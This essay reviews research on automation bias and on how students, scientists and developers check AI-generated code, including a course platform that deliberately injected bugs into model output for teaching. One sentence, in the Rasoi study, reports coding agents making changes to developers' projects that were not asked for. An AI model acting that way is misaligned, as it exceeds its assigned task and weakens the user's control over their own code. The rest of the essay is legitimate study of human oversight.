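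*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) makes a criticism similar to Moray and Inagaki's. Bagheri and Jamieson modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the model recommended, but they became more efficient over time. Complacent participants would be expected to become less efficient, watching the machine less carefully as they got used to it.

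In their model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the calculation above, the best interval is longer when faults are rarer. An "optimal" rate depends on which costs the modeller includes, so a researcher who accuses operators of complacency has to defend the choice of costs as well as the measurements.

The Berlin measure only partly answers the objection. Counting the readings participants opened is much better than inferring complacency from missed faults, but it doesn't establish that a complete check was worth the time. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, one diagnosis in 19 was wrong. If a cross-check took 15 seconds and a wrong repair wasted two minutes, a perfect check would save only about six seconds per diagnosis on average. With these invented but not unreasonable times, a participant who cared only about speed should not have checked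 at all. Participants nevertheless opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, perhaps because the experimenters had told them to cross-check every diagnosis, or because a wrong repair to a life-support system seems to matter more than two lost minutes.

They also checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the steps when a diagnosis required only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to rule out an alternative. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, which is roughly how a person can check less without losing much accuracy. But 11 of them opened everything and still followed the wrong advice.

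Relying on an aid can also be better overall, even if it causes some errors. With the aid in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, participants diagnosed almost 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, against about 91% without it. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 57% of participants still found the right one. If these rates stayed fixed, the aid would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about a fifth of its diagnoses were wrong. *Automation* reports a similar comparison, with 88.67% accuracy with an aid and 83.68% without, on events where the aid made no error.

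### Whether rare faults are easier to miss

The calculation for code assumed that a check exposes the same share of faults however common they are. Research on visual search gives a reason to doubt this, because people who seldom find anything get quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30% when one display in a hundred did.

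Some of these misses were hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Participants had apparently got so used to pressing the "no" key that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with simulated airport baggage in 2009, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. So hasty key presses best explain the misses in simple displays.

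A large rise in the miss rate need not mean that more faults are accepted. If someone checked 1,000 programs one by one and missed faults at the 2005 rates, they would miss 35 faults when half of the programs were faulty, but only three when one in a hundred was. Each fault in the second case would be about four times as likely to get through, which matters most where a single fault can do serious damage.

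Reading code resembles visual search in that the reader has to decide when to stop, and a reader who has seen 50 correct programs in a row has good reason to stop early. Some faults, such as a misspelled function name or a password left in the text, are also visible in the way a tool in a suitcase is. A similar effect seems likely for these faults.

Most logic faults are different, because a reader can see `numbers[i] <= 0` clearly without realising that it counts zeros. Looking longer doesn't help a reader who can't trace the code, and a reader who can trace it may catch the fault at once, however rare such faults are. Programmers also have minutes rather than the seconds given to participants in search experiments, and they can run the code. The figures from visual search therefore shouldn't be used to predict miss rates for code, although the tendency to stop early probably carries over.

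The process-control results do not settle the matter either. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, some participants received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others received 20. Among those who had not already experienced a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and three of 22 after the long one. This is the opposite of what the rare-target effect would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Twenty correct diagnoses is also far fewer than the hundreds of correct programs a student may now receive in a semester.

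In Zi and colleagues' experiment with beginners, half of the programs were faulty. If people read code less carefully when faults are rare, experiments with so many faulty programs will overestimate how well people read code in ordinary use.

### Whether asking people to verify helps

Participants in all three Berlin experiments in the table were explicitly told to cross-check the aid, yet in one experiment 74% followed its wrong diagnosis. This suggests that reminding people to check may not be enough. Every group received the instruction, however, so the experiments cannot show how much it helped. Participants might have checked even less without it.

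In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can at least be reduced, since far fewer participants followed wrong advice after an early failure, although some still did.

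*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) is a more recent and somewhat more hopeful review, covering 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. The reviewers found that explaining an AI system's advice may make people more willing to accept the system but often doesn't improve their decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The reviewers see more promise in getting users to engage with the advice, because putting more effort into verifying it has reduced complacency towards wrong recommendations. They suggest designing explanations that encourage people to verify the advice independently.

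This is stronger evidence for verifying advice than for prompting people to verify it. People who put more effort into checking may follow wrong advice less often, but a reminder won't necessarily make them put in that effort. A reminder also doesn't make a long program easier to check. This matters because a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Romeo and Conti, found that people were more likely to trust a system unduly when its output was harder to verify.

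The review's findings also may not apply well to students and programmers. Romeo and Conti searched for studies of professionals in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration, and excluded conference papers, where researchers publish much of the work on programming. They also treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, which is reasonable for a broad review but obscures a difference that matters for reminders. A reminder could prompt someone who had skipped a reading to open it, but it would not have helped the three participants who had opened the nitrogen reading and still believed that the flow was normal.

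## A course that put bugs into generated code on purpose

People in the Berlin experiments followed wrong advice less often if the aid had already failed them once, and a programming teacher might want to give students a similar experience with generated code. But current models usually get introductory exercises right, so Pădurean and colleagues had their platform deliberately add small faults, or injected bugs, to correct generated code before students saw it. The researchers call a fault that was already in the model's code a natural bug.

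The study took place in Auckland's introductory C course in the second semester of 2025, a year after the platform was first deployed there. Students had a week to complete a graded lab at home, which reused five tasks from the 2024 labs: counting negative numbers, finding the last zero, sorting part of an array, spreading 1s through a matrix and adding binary numbers. They earned credit for solving any two. Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 tried at least one task and 897 solved at least two. The analysis covers 2,636 sessions, each one student's whole attempt at one task.

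### How the platform broke a correct program

When a student sent a prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it against the hidden tests before showing it to the student. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the platform sent it back to the same model with instructions to act as an expert in injecting bugs. The model proposed five altered versions, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did, the student received the original code.

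One injected bug in the last-zero task changed a single line:

```c
return i;        // original
return i + 1;    // what the student saw
```

The altered function gives an answer that is one too high whenever the array contains a zero. Another bug, in the sorting task, changed where the inner loop starts:

```c
for (int j = i + 1; j <= end; j++)    // original
for (int j = start; j <= end; j++)    // what the student saw
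```

The original loop compares each element only with those after it. The altered one goes back to the beginning of the segment every time and swaps elements that were already in order.

Running either program produced a failed test, and the student could then edit the code or send another prompt. The interface did not show whether a bug was natural or injected.

Students received the original, correct program in about 7% of turns, where a turn is whatever a student does in response to one reply from the model. These were about 14% of the programs that had passed the tests. The share was 3% for the last-zero task and 25% for the sorting task, so a student who kept asking for a new sorting program had a fair chance of eventually getting one that worked. But students generally had to repair code by hand to finish, because about 93% of the programs they saw were faulty, roughly half of them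 because the platform had added bugs.

### What students did after the first faulty program

The main comparison uses only the first reply in each session, if it contained a faulty program. This avoids counting the same student many times on one task.

| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Student sent a new prompt first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
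| Next attempt succeeded | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Success among those who edited | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Success among those who prompted | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Median size of an edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

Deleting ` + 1` from `return i + 1;` removes four characters. Students usually needed only one run to get an injected bug fixed, although an "attempt" at editing could include several edits and runs if the student did not send another prompt in between.

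Pădurean and colleagues measured success differently after a new prompt, counting the prompt as successful if the model's next program would have passed the tests before the platform altered it. A student could therefore be counted as successful and still have received another broken program. According to the combined figures in the table, students repaired the program by hand in about 62% of first encounters with an injected bug. In another 28%, the model simply wrote correct code again.

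When the researchers included every turn, the share of injected bugs that students responded to by editing the code fell from 67.6% to 49.1%. The share could fall even if students were just as willing to edit, because a student who repairs a program by hand finishes the task, while one who prompts again will probably get another injected bug and add another turn to the count.

Judging by their prompts, students seemed to respond differently to the two kinds of bug. The researchers classified a sample of 204 prompts by strategy. After a first natural bug, 31% corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs or return type) and 28% extended the description of the task. After injected bugs, counting all turns, the most common strategy, at 33%, was to guide the model towards a fix.

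### Why injected bugs are not necessarily easier

A student meets an injected bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce a correct program. By then the student has probably understood the task, and the program is one small change away from passing. A natural bug often means that the student misread the picture or left something out, and the code may be far from what the task requires. Because of these differences, the researchers do not draw the causal conclusion from the table that students find injected bugs easier to fix.

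In one published session, a student responded to one problem with a new prompt and to another by editing the code, and both choices suited the problem. The student first misread the sorting picture and asked for a function that reverses part of an array. After the model wrote one, the student noticed the mistake and asked for a sort instead. The model then wrote a correct program, the platform added a bug by changing the start of the inner loop, and the student edited the code by hand.

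The overall figures for natural bugs also include more sessions on the hardest task, binary addition. In that task, 93% of first replies contained a natural bug and only 4% an injected one, and students solved it in only 51% of sessions. This cannot explain the whole gap in success, which also appeared within each of the other four tasks. But students showed a clear preference for editing injected bugs only in the counting and last-zero tasks, and in the sorting task their edits to injected bugs were not reliably smaller than their edits to natural ones.

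A fair test of difficulty would start from the same correct program and randomly assign students different kinds of bugs. The current design can't do this for natural bugs, because those come with the student's own misunderstanding.

### What students said they learned

After the lab, about 52% of students agreed that they found it easy to locate and fix bugs, and 34% were neutral. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. In 204 written answers about what students had gained, the most common themes were understanding code and debugging. One student compared the exercise to training with chess puzzles, which helps a player find tactics in real games. Another had decided to try writing code alone first, and to use AI code only if they understood it.

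These answers are encouraging, but the question asked what *benefits* this version of the exercise offered for learning, so it didn't prompt students to say that it had none. The answers also don't show whether students got better at anything, since people can find an exercise useful without improving.

The exercise may also have misled some students. One suspected that models deliberately give wrong answers so that people will send more prompts. In this lab, the model had often solved the task before the platform asked it to add bugs to the solution. Students who saw nearly all the programs fail could also overestimate how often models get such tasks wrong. That would encourage checking for a while, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much checking later code needs. Teachers could easily correct the impression by telling students afterwards which bugs the platform had injected.

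### Repair after the tests have found the fault

Before students began, the instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully and edit it where necessary. As in the first deployment, students learned from a failed run that this particular program was wrong, whether or not they had suspected it. They then only had to find the faulty line and repair it.

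The students were good at this. A four-character edit that passes on the first run is hard to make without reading the code closely, so the exercise clearly got many of them to do that. Professional programmers spend much of their time reading code to find and fix bugs, and students get no practice at this in a lab where the model gets everything right.

But a student can write a repair that passes the tests without finding the original fault. Suppose the altered sorting program's outer loop covers the whole segment, and the program swaps two elements when `array[i] > array[j]`. It then turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 2, 1. A student who sees this in the failed test may decide that the comparison is backwards and change `>` to `<`. The program now sorts correctly, even though the inner loop still starts in the wrong place and the student edited a line that the platform never touched.

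Some students may also have had help, since they worked at home and could paste the code into another chatbot. Even an older model would have been effective. In *Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Denny and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 found 99.2% of the bugs in short C functions.

MacNeil and colleagues gave 964 first-year students three functions, each with a single loop over an array. Each function was either correct or had one small bug: a wrong operator, a wrong expression or an access outside the array. Students had to say what each function was for and list any errors. They had no test results, but they were told that the code might contain errors. They found 34.5% of the bugs. The researchers expect people to find even fewer in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look.

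The 34.5% in MacNeil and colleagues' study is far below the 92.2% of students who successfully edited an injected bug, although the faults were of much the same kind. The comparison is imperfect because MacNeil and colleagues' students had no description of the task, had to work out the function's purpose from the code, and could not test a repair. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many students who can fix a fault once a test has failed would not have noticed it on their own.

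Students can submit code with faults that no test reveals, even when they say they are sceptical. In *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), 61 students were not told that their assistant suggested insecure code. About 95% submitted it, including many who had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code.

In the earlier study of the Python course, students mostly edited code after a failed run, which also suggests that failure prompts them to work on it. Pădurean and colleagues recorded 13,305 interactions in that study, with no injected bugs, and only about 16% of sessions on the basic problems contained an edit. Most edits changed a single line, which the researchers call "last-mile repair".

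Editing is also a poor measure of how carefully someone checks. On the basic problems in that course, students who scored higher in supervised programming tests edited in 9.6% of their sessions, compared with 21.5% for the rest. They also needed fewer messages to reach a solution. The researchers think these students wrote better prompts and so had less to repair, though they did not analyse the prompts. If so, a high editing rate can mean that there was more to repair, and the 67.6% in the C course does not by itself show that students were overseeing the model closely.

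The C study also cannot show that injecting bugs changed how students check code. Every student had the same warning and the same altered code, so there was no comparison group. Nobody tested the students later, with or without injected bugs. Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose comparing classes with and without injection, and testing code comprehension and debugging before and after.

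They hope students will get into the habit of verifying code before trusting it. Students could just as easily come to rely on running it and fixing whatever fails, which works well as long as someone else has written the tests.

### Measuring whether students notice faults

The existing logs may contain some evidence of detection. The published analysis records whether a student edited or prompted first, but does not separate edits made before running the program from edits made after it failed. A student who changed `return i + 1;` back to `return i;` before the first run found the fault without help from the tests, although the warning had made them wary.

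In nearly 500 turns, students received a correct program that had not been altered. The researchers left these turns out because there was no bug to fix, but the correct programs would provide a comparison. If students edited them before running them about as often as they edited the broken ones, they were probably reacting to the warning. If students left the correct programs alone and changed the right line in the broken ones, they could tell which programs had bugs.

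A new experiment could measure this directly by showing each student a task description and a finished program, with no test results, and requiring them to accept or reject the program. The bug-injection system can already supply the programs, since it produces a correct program and a faulty version that differs by only a line or so. Researchers could randomly assign each student one of the two. They would need to report both how often students reject faulty programs and how often they reject correct ones, because a student who rejects everything catches every fault. In the 2025 lab, that student would also have been correct about 93% of the time without reading any code.

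Students should have to give an explicit verdict. MacNeil and colleagues counted a blank answer as a judgement that the code had no bugs, and reported that students judged 92.8% of correct programs correctly. But 483 of the 649 answers behind that figure were blank, and without them the rate is about 76%. Students who reject a program should also have to mark the faulty line or give an input that makes it fail, because otherwise a correct rejection could be a lucky guess.

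Kaufman, Murali and colleagues used a similar design for their study of assertions, with half of the items incorrect. They gave each person ten items because pilot participants began to lose attention after that. Participants who recognised an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who wrongly accepted one spent 97 seconds. For correct assertions, the time hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Recording time in a student experiment could show whether students tend to miss faults after a quick look, though a long look may result from noticing something odd.

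Making half of the programs faulty gives the most information per student, but it also makes students more suspicious than normal. A course as large as Auckland's could use a lower share. If 900 students each judged ten programs, with one faulty on average, they would make about 900 decisions about faulty programs. Researchers could warn half of the students and give the other half only the task. With about 450 such decisions in each group, they could estimate the warning's effect on the detection rate to within about seven percentage points either way.

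Some students should be able to run the program on their own inputs, still without seeing the right answers. This is closer to how people use generated code outside a course, and it would show how much running the program helps when students have to recognise a wrong output themselves.

The same test could show whether injected bugs have a lasting effect. Half of a class would do the lab with injected bugs and half without, and everyone would take an unannounced accept-or-reject test several weeks later. If the first group rejected more faulty programs than the second but no more correct ones, the exercise would have taught them to find faults. If they rejected more of both, they might only have learned to distrust the model.

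## Interfaces that make checking cheaper or harder to skip

Designers can change what students have to check by putting bugs into generated code. They can also leave the code alone and change the editor. Some editors show what a program does as it runs, so users can check it at a glance instead of in several steps. Others withhold the code, or block its use, until the user has done some work on it.

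*Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents (AI systems that edit and run code over many steps), cites a study in which checking took up 22.4% of the time people spent programming with AI. A quicker check is worth making even when faults are rarer. A check that takes 20 seconds is worthwhile even if it saves only 36 seconds on average.

### Run-time values beside the code

In live programming, the editor runs a program continuously and displays the values its variables take. Ferdowsi and colleagues tested whether this helps people judge generated code. Their participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Seven of the 17 had never used an AI assistant. All used a Python editor that offered AI suggestions. For eight participants, boxes beside the code showed the values at each line and updated with every edit. The other nine had a Run button and an output panel,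 and had to add print statements to see anything the program did not already print.

Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, with five ready-made suggestions per task. One task was to find the most frequent two-letter sequence, and none of its suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics about dogs of three sizes using pandas, a Python library for tables of data, and to fill in missing values with the average for the dog's size. Two of its suggestions were correct.

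| Outcome | Letter pairs: live values | Letter pairs: Run button | Dogs: live values | Dogs: Run button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a correct solution | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Found the fault but ran out of time to fix it | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Submitted a wrong solution without noticing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of time before judging the suggestions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three people who accepted the wrong tie-breaking had only the Run button. The researchers count the three people who ran out of time on the dogs task as relying too little on the AI, but they had not decided whether to accept the correct suggestions, which is not quite the same as rejecting them. One of them ran several suggestions but saw output only from the one that ended in a print statement. Another added a print statement to each suggestion and then forgot which ones had looked good.

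On either task alone, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Failures among five of nine people versus none of eight would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but that count combines two kinds of failure, and nobody planned it before seeing the results.

In the letter-pair task, five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie because the boxes showed several letter pairs with the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way. Two of the three people who accepted a wrong suggestion had run it, so a faster Run button would not have helped them; they needed to see the counts. Live values therefore probably raised the detection rate, *d*, as well as the probability of checking, *c*, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

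The boxes would have shown nothing wrong on a string without a tie. Live programming makes it easier to look at a run, but someone still has to choose the input. Automatic tests do not always remove that work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely write tests before prompting, and that the AI instead writes them along with the code.

The effect on mental effort depended on the task. On the dogs task, people with live values reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. On the letter-pair task there was no significant difference, and if anything, people with live values felt slightly less successful. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute this to debugging. Everyone with live values tried to fix the code, and half of them ran out of time. The three people without live values who overlooked the fault had nothing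 left to do, so low reported effort can be a sign that someone missed a problem.

People with live values also read less. On the dogs task, they had the suggestions panel in focus for a median of 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. One said, "I didn't look too closely in the actual code". Not reading the code closely is reasonable for a calculation that only has to work once, but reading is the only check that can catch faults on inputs nobody has tried.

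### Work that learners cannot skip

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven techniques that require a learner to do something with generated code before using it. They call this added effort "friction".

| Technique | What the learner has to do | When the finished code appears |
|---|---|---|
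| Guided-Write-Over | Type over each line while reading explanations of its parts | Line by line |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Put scrambled lines in the right order and indent them | After the work |
| Verify-and-Review | Find and fix three or four errors that the AI has added | After the work |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Write the program from an outline in ordinary language | After the work |
| Explain-before-Usage | Answer questions about parts of the code | Before the work |
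| Lead-and-Reveal | Say what the program should do next, then see that line | Line by line |
| Trace-and-Predict | Step through a run and predict the values of variables | Before the work |

The first study had 82 students from a data structures course. The researchers divided them into eight groups of 10 or 11, one for each technique and one that received the code and an explanation straight away. After four tasks with AI, the students did two similar tasks without it. The Lead-and-Reveal group did best, averaging 58.3, compared with 31.5 for the group that received the code straight away.

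That looks like a large benefit, but scores varied so much within groups that it could be due to chance. The *p*-value was 0.058 after adjusting for a pre-test, above the threshold of 0.007 that the researchers had set because they were making seven comparisons. They estimate that 153 participants would have been enough to detect an effect, but this assumes the differences they observed were real.

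In Lead-and-Reveal, the student types a request and the AI writes the whole program, but the interface keeps it hidden. The AI then turns the program into a series of questions about what has to happen at each step. The student has up to three attempts at each question, and then the matching line appears with an explanation of what it contributes. This repeats until the whole program is visible and the student can use it. For a function that counts negative numbers, one question might be when the count should go up. A student who answers "when the number is below zero" would then see `if (numbers[i] < 0)`.

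The first study used multiple-choice questions. In a follow-up with 42 students, the researchers had them answer in their own words, with feedback from the AI. They also made Trace-and-Predict harder. Each student used both techniques and plain generated code, on different topics, and later filled in missing lines in similar programs without AI.

| | Plain code | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
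|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Average time with the technique | 7.8 minutes | 14.3 minutes | 20.9 minutes |
| Average reported workload | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

Lead-and-Reveal now had the lowest average score, though these differences could also be due to chance. So neither study shows that it improves learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call it the most effective technique, mainly because students' confidence that they could write such code without AI was more closely related to how well they later did.

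The evidence for that is weak too. Of the three correlations, only the 0.26 was statistically significant, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.16 could easily arise by chance. The published *p*-values fit 84 observations, so the researchers seem to have counted each student's two tasks separately. With 42 independent observations, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant. A correlation also shows only whether the more confident students did better, so it would be just as high if every student overestimated their score by the same amount.

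Lead-and-Reveal took about 1.8 times as long as plain code, but students did not report a higher workload. Ten students complained that it was inflexible, nine that it took too long, and eight that some feedback was hard to interpret. In the first study, a student who used Lead-and-Reveal felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". Trace-and-Predict took about 2.7 times as long as plain code, and 15 students said they would be reluctant to use it.

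### Why the engagement studies did not measure fault catching

The researchers prepared the code in advance and assumed it was correct, so students had no natural faults to catch. Lead-and-Reveal might help students catch such faults. A student who has just answered "below zero" and then sees `<= 0` can compare the two, much as if they had written down expected results before seeing the code. But the AI bases its questions on the hidden program. If that program wrongly counts zeros, the AI might mark "below zero" as incomplete and steer the student towards the fault. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the questions could seem less valuable if the final code is wrong, and suggest running tests on it first.

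Verify-and-Review comes closest to giving students practice in catching faults, but they knew that the code contained errors, a button highlighted the remaining faulty lines, and the hints eventually gave the correction. Six of the 11 students who used it said the errors confused them, and the group's average frustration was 72.7, compared with 46.7 for plain code. The researchers scored the students' programming afterwards but do not report how many errors the students found without help.

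Some techniques may have reduced later checking. Students could still run the code after finishing the required work, and those who received plain code ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times after Trace-and-Predict and 0.3 times after Interactive-Pseudo-Code. As the researchers suggest, students had probably seen enough of the program's behaviour already. This did no harm when the code was correct, but a student who has carefully traced one sample input through a faulty program might feel that the checking is done, even if the fault appears only on another input.

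### Too expensive to check, or too finished to question

The two kinds of interface are based on different explanations of why people skip checks. According to Ferdowsi and colleagues, people know they could check, but they check less because finding the right values takes time and effort. If this is correct, the remedy is to make checks quicker and easier, and compulsory questions mostly make the tool slower.

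The other explanation is that complete, well-presented code looks finished, so people never think to check it. If so, they may ignore even a check that takes no effort unless something interrupts them. Psychologists call this interruption a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop before they settle on an answer.

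Both accounts have some support outside programming education. *Waypoint* cites research in which people over-relied on an AI less when its output took less effort to engage with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that tested forcing functions with 199 people. Explanations had not reduced over-reliance. The forcing functions did, but they did not eliminate it, and the interventions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

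Live programming doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it makes checking both easier and harder to skip. A person who thinks the code is finished will still see two equal counts beside it. A better test would add a third group who could see the same values by pressing a key. If they caught as many faults as people who always saw the values, the effort of checking would be the more likely obstacle. If they seldom pressed the key, it would be hard to blame the effort.

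Compulsory work also has a drawback for catching faults, because people have to do it on correct programs too. In the follow-up study, Lead-and-Reveal added about 6.4 minutes per program. If 2% of programs are faulty, that is more than five hours of extra work for each faulty program, whether or not the work exposes the fault. Students may still benefit, since working through correct code can teach them something. But a programmer with a deadline could have less time for the code where a fault would do the most damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues against applying the same friction everywhere.

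### Tests with newer models

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that an interface can make checking faster. Its system, VibeTrace, displays a coding agent's work as a branching diagram of steps. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why, using the diagram for five questions and an ordinary text log for the other five. They answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds with the diagram, compared with 76% in about 100 seconds with the log.

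This agrees with the older result, and here the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. But every question told people to look for something, so the experiment shows that checks were faster and more accurate, but not whether people would check more often. In a separate trial, eight experienced users generally looked up the part of the diagram they had a question about rather than following the whole run. The diagram also highlights failed steps, but a program that wrongly counts zeros may run without any step failing.

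In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers diagrams of how an agent had changed the structure of their own projects. Over a week, the diagrams helped them notice changes they had not asked for. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many unwanted changes the developers missed.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on how requiring students to do some of the coding affects their understanding. In the study, 54 students built a web game with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code, and they still preferred the agent.

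This supports the idea that people understand code better when they have to work on it. It does not show that answering questions about finished code has the same effect, because the chatbot group did most of the programming themselves. Some students with the agent said they saw no need to review its changes when they could preview the website. They relied on an easy look at the result instead of reading the code, much like the people who watched live values on the dogs task.

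Studies of learning have added little to the case for friction. *AI literacy over tool design* (Azimi, 2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students either to a coach that gave a limited number of hints and wrote no code, or to any AI tools they liked. Both groups performed equally well on assignments, but students with the coach reported more confidence, so the study doesn't support the idea that friction makes self-assessment more accurate. Several students with the coach complained about the limit, and a few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted tools.

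*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, by Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, reports that beginners improved after using an assistant that asked guiding questions and withheld solutions. The study had only 19 students and no group without the assistant, so practice alone might explain the improvement. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), students discussed their code in review interviews. Of those surveyed, 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI, but test scores did not change significantly.

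Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, directly measured how well students catch faults. They gave 55 students an editor in which Google's Gemini 3 suggested one line at a time, and secretly mixed in suggestions that were wrong for the task, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73.

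Part of that correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts most suggestions without reading them will also accept most of the wrong ones. To measure judgement, the researchers would also need to report how often each student accepted correct suggestions.

The correlation between accepting wrong suggestions and the number of tests a student's program passed was only −0.17. Students who caught the planted errors were therefore not much more likely to finish with a working program, and a good score on the task is weak evidence of how well someone catches faults. Researchers could use the same editor to test both kinds of interface. They could randomly assign students to see live values, to answer a question before accepting a line, or to use the editor as it is, and then compare how many wrong and correct suggestions each group accepts.

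## Researchers and experienced programmers checking AI-generated code

Most of the students in these studies wrote programs that nobody would use afterwards, and a missed fault would at most lower their mark. Scientists may publish results that depend on generated code, and developers may ship it to customers, so both have more reason than students to check it. They also usually have more experience of programs going wrong. But most of the evidence about them is self-reported, and little of it shows how many faults they catch.

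### How researchers describe their checks

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analyses 506 written survey responses from researchers who program, collected in the summer of 2025. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities. The sample was relatively junior, with a median of six years of programming experience, and 40.5% were student research assistants.

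| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a graph the code produced | 16.2% |
| Comparing the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Unit tests or another set of tests | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers counted a check only if the account mentioned it. If someone wrote only that the graph looked right, the researchers did not count them as having run the code, although there would have been no graph otherwise. Even so, the figure for unit tests is low, since 28.7% of the same people said they regularly used them. Perhaps they wrote tests only for code they meant to keep, or did not think to mention them.

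People with more programming experience did not report different checks, but whether people trusted the tool or themselves more did vary with experience. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool's ability to do the task above their own, while those with more tended to rate their own ability higher.

Respondents also rated how confident they were in evaluating the tool's output. This confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It was higher among people who felt able to do the task alone (0.30), which makes sense because someone who could have written the code is better placed to judge it. It was also higher among people who trusted the tool (0.33). Some of that confidence may be misplaced, since trusting a tool does not make anyone better at spotting its mistakes. Alternatively, people may trust the tool most on easy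 tasks, where the output is also easy to judge.

### What a run without errors leaves unexamined

When a program runs but gives a wrong answer, a student can often catch the mistake by comparing the result with sample outputs. A scientist may be running the program to find an answer nobody knows yet, and so have no correct output to compare it with.

O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists at the University of Michigan for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* and looked at some of their chat logs. One scientist had asked ChatGPT to write a program from the methods section of a paper. The program had to smooth a recorded signal over a window of a certain length, then merge bursts of activity that were close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of code that ran, but the smoothing window was twice as long as it should have been, and the code under the comment "merge close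 bursts" did not merge anything. The scientist accepted the program and noticed nothing odd until O'Brien asked about it.

Two tiny inputs could have exposed both faults. If the smoothing is a moving average over 10 points, a single spike of height 1 should become 10 points of height 0.1, whereas a window twice as long would give 20 points of height 0.05. Two bursts closer together than the limit should come out as one, but the faulty program would return two. The researcher can work out these answers without knowing the right result for the real recording. One respondent in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* similarly made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the generated code on them.

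Another scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that collected data from cameras, and asked for a new feature. The new version left out the code that switched the cameras on, and the scientist found out the next day that the cameras had recorded nothing overnight. The quickest check would have been to compare the old and new versions line by line, which many editors can do automatically.

The third case involved two functions that a former employee had written to check whether participants in an online study were paying attention. A researcher asked ChatGPT which one to use, and it recommended one for its style and error handling. But the functions did different things. One told participants to raise their computer's volume and try again, while the other did not mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts. Either could have run without errors, so running them would not have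 shown which one the study needed.

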